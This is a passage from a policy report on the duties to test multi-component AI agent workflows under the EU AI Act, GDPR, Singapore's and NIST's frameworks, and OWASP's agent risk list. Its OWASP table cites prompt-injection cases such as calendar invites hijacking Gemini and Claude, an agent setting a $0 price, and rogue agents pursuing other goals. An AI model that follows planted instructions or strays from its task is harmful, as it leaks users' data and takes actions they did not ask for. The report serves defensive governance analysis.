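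The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would remove this exemption for a system that belongs to a larger one whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. Arthur Cox, another law firm, notes that the principle extends to interconnected agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The shop therefore could not rely on the exemption by arguing that one model only shortens text and another only sorts it. Having the owner make the decision would not prevent the system from being high-risk either.

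This is the clearest sign that EU regulators intend to judge the composed system rather than each part separately, but it is only a draft. Addleshaw Goddard points out that even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What suppliers must hand over

A shop that becomes a provider in this way needs information from the companies that made the parts. Article 25 requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added this detail in July 2026 and made breaches punishable by fines. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

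This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A platform could therefore avoid handing anything over by adding a sentence to its terms. The shop would still be responsible for the CV workflow but would have to test it without the platform's list of known failures.

A separate paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This could bring in the courier and the model developer as well as the platform. The requirement does not cover free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models, so the developer of a free, open-source connector would not have to make such an agreement with the shop. A small shop would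 also have little power to negotiate with a large AI company. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may publish voluntary model contract terms, which could help.

The Act is least clear about later changes. A modification is "substantial" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. The courier connector would be a good test of this definition, because it created a new risk without changing the model. A company that added something similar to a high-risk system it had bought might become the provider without realising it. In June 2026, the AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE.

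### What applies in December 2026

Neither the high-risk duties nor Article 25 applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

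A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the furniture shop started its CV workflow in 2026 and never redesigned it, the shop could keep using it indefinitely without doing the tests the Act would otherwise require.

Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. A shop whose workflow writes to customers may therefore have to tell them that they are dealing with AI, but it does not have to test the workflow for leaks.

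The AI Act thus imposes no testing duty on the ordinary order workflow, either now or after the postponed rules take effect, but data protection law does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the AI Act leaves in place, requires organisations that handle personal data to protect it in proportion to the risk. Where appropriate, this includes regularly testing whether the protections work. The duty covers both the shop, which decides how to use its customers' data, and the platform, which processes the data for the shop.

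For an office workflow in the EU, the GDPR matters more than the AI Act, although it does not mention planted instructions or explain how to test a chain of models. It takes cost into account, so a small shop need not do as much as a bank. But after a leak, a shop that had never checked whether one customer could obtain another's record would struggle to show that it had met its duty under the GDPR.

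### Singapore, the United States and the cybersecurity agencies

Official guidance outside the EU is more specific about agents, but it is voluntary. On 22 January 2026, Singapore launched a governance framework designed specifically for AI agents, the first in the world according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). It asks organisations to assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. The government issued an updated version on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

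Singapore's framework for agentic AI applies to companies that use other people's agents as well as those that build their own. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A furniture shop in Singapore that ignored the framework would therefore still be responsible for its agents, even if they ran on another company's platform.

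Singapore has also tried testing whole applications. In its 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot, 16 specialist testing companies worked with 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI. They tested the applications in their actual business settings rather than testing only the underlying models. This shows that such testing is practical for organisations that volunteer, though they may be better prepared than most.

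In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents. The request imposed no duties and suggests that CAISI was still working out what to recommend.

National cybersecurity agencies have advised both suppliers and users. In *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), British, American and other agencies say that providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations that run AI systems made by others to have outside experts test a system that is ready to deploy. Neither is binding,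 and both came out before most of the products in the cases above.

### What OWASP's list covers

A tester also needs to know what to look for. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, released a list of ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. The table gives an example of each. The last two examples are hypothetical, and the others come from incidents and tests in earlier sections.

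| Risk on the list | Example |
|---|---|
| Hijacking an agent's goal | A calendar invitation makes Gemini open the windows |
| Misuse of tools | A travel agent uses its booking tool to set a price of $0 |
| Abuse of identity and privilege | A ServiceNow agent copies a restricted ticket with an administrator's rights |
| Weaknesses in the supply chain | Thieves use Drift's tokens to take its customers' data |
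| Unexpected code execution | Claude runs code because a calendar event said to |
| Poisoned memory or context | A planted document passes as company policy |
| Insecure communication between agents | A false error report changes which agent works next |
| Cascading failures | A wrong cost figure spreads through a financial report |
| Exploiting people's trust in agents | An employee approves a harmful action because the agent recommended it |
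| Rogue agents | An agent pursues something other than its assigned task |

The list covers the failures in this field well, and several entries concern links between components. But it does not include a test procedure or specify who should do the testing. A company could check each risk in each component without ever sending a hostile email through the whole chain.

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a response to the NIST request, compared 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to systems of several agents. OWASP's agent security project came first, with 65.3% coverage. This sounds better than it probably is. The scores appear to run from 1 to 3, so 65.3% would correspond to an average of about 1.96, just below the 2 that the researchers expected as a minimum. A framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. Measured from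 the bottom of the scale, OWASP's coverage would be about 48%:

(1.96 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.48

This reading would also explain why the researchers report 65.3% but say that no framework covers most of any category. Their list of threats is open to question, because a generative AI model produced the first 1,700 candidates and the initial expert review relied on one certified professional. The ranking is useful for choosing a starting point, but the percentages are little help in judging how safe a company would be if it followed a framework.

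### What is binding

| Rule or guidance | Who should test | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations that handle personal data | Yes |
| AI Act: most powerful models | The model's developer | Yes |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | The system's provider | Not until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Singapore's framework | The organisation that deploys the agent | No |
| NIST's framework | Any organisation that adopts it | No |
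| Joint agency guidance | Suppliers and deployers | No |
| OWASP's list | Does not assign the work | No |

### Should the deployer, the platform or an outsider test?

People who think the deployer should do the testing argue that only the deployer knows how the system is configured and what the workflow is for. The furniture shop knows that it added a courier connector last week and that a customer should never see a stranger's address. Tenable's travel agent had permission to change prices, which was a mistake only because the business did not want customers to set them. No supplier could have known that for certain.

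But a deployer can know what a workflow is for without knowing how it works. A ServiceNow administrator who has never heard of agent discovery cannot test for it, and a deployer cannot schedule a new test for an unannounced model update.

The platform can see these connections and change the defaults for everyone. The argument against making it responsible for testing is that it has too many customers and possible workflows. Zapier's 8,000 applications alone form almost 64 million ordered pairs (8,000 × 7,999), more than any company could test.

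A platform can see which combinations of tools its customers use, test the common ones, and warn a customer when adding a connector would let text from strangers trigger the release of private data. It could also supply a safe copy of the workflow and a set of hostile emails to run through it. The customer would then only have to decide which results were unacceptable, which it is best placed to do. This seems fairer than expecting every small business to become a security tester, but platforms have a commercial reason to resist it, since warnings make a product look dangerous and slow down new customers.

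The deployer wants its workflow running and the platform wants to sell subscriptions, so neither gains much by finding a flaw. This conflict of interest is the main argument for outside assessors. Outsiders found both the ServiceNow and Claude Desktop problems, which the vendors then described as intended behaviour. Yet Staufer and colleagues could document outside testing for only three of the 30 agents they studied: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex.

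Outside assessors have conflicts of interest of their own. Many sell protection against the problems they report, and an assessor who depends on a client for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. An assessment also goes out of date when the workflow changes, and a small shop could not afford a new one every time it added a connector.

Outside assessment makes more sense where a mistake could make someone lose a job or be refused a loan. EU law will rarely require it even in those cases. Among the systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, only biometric ones currently fall under the AI Act's rules for outside assessors. If the furniture shop uses its workflow to rank applicants, it will be allowed to do its own assessment.
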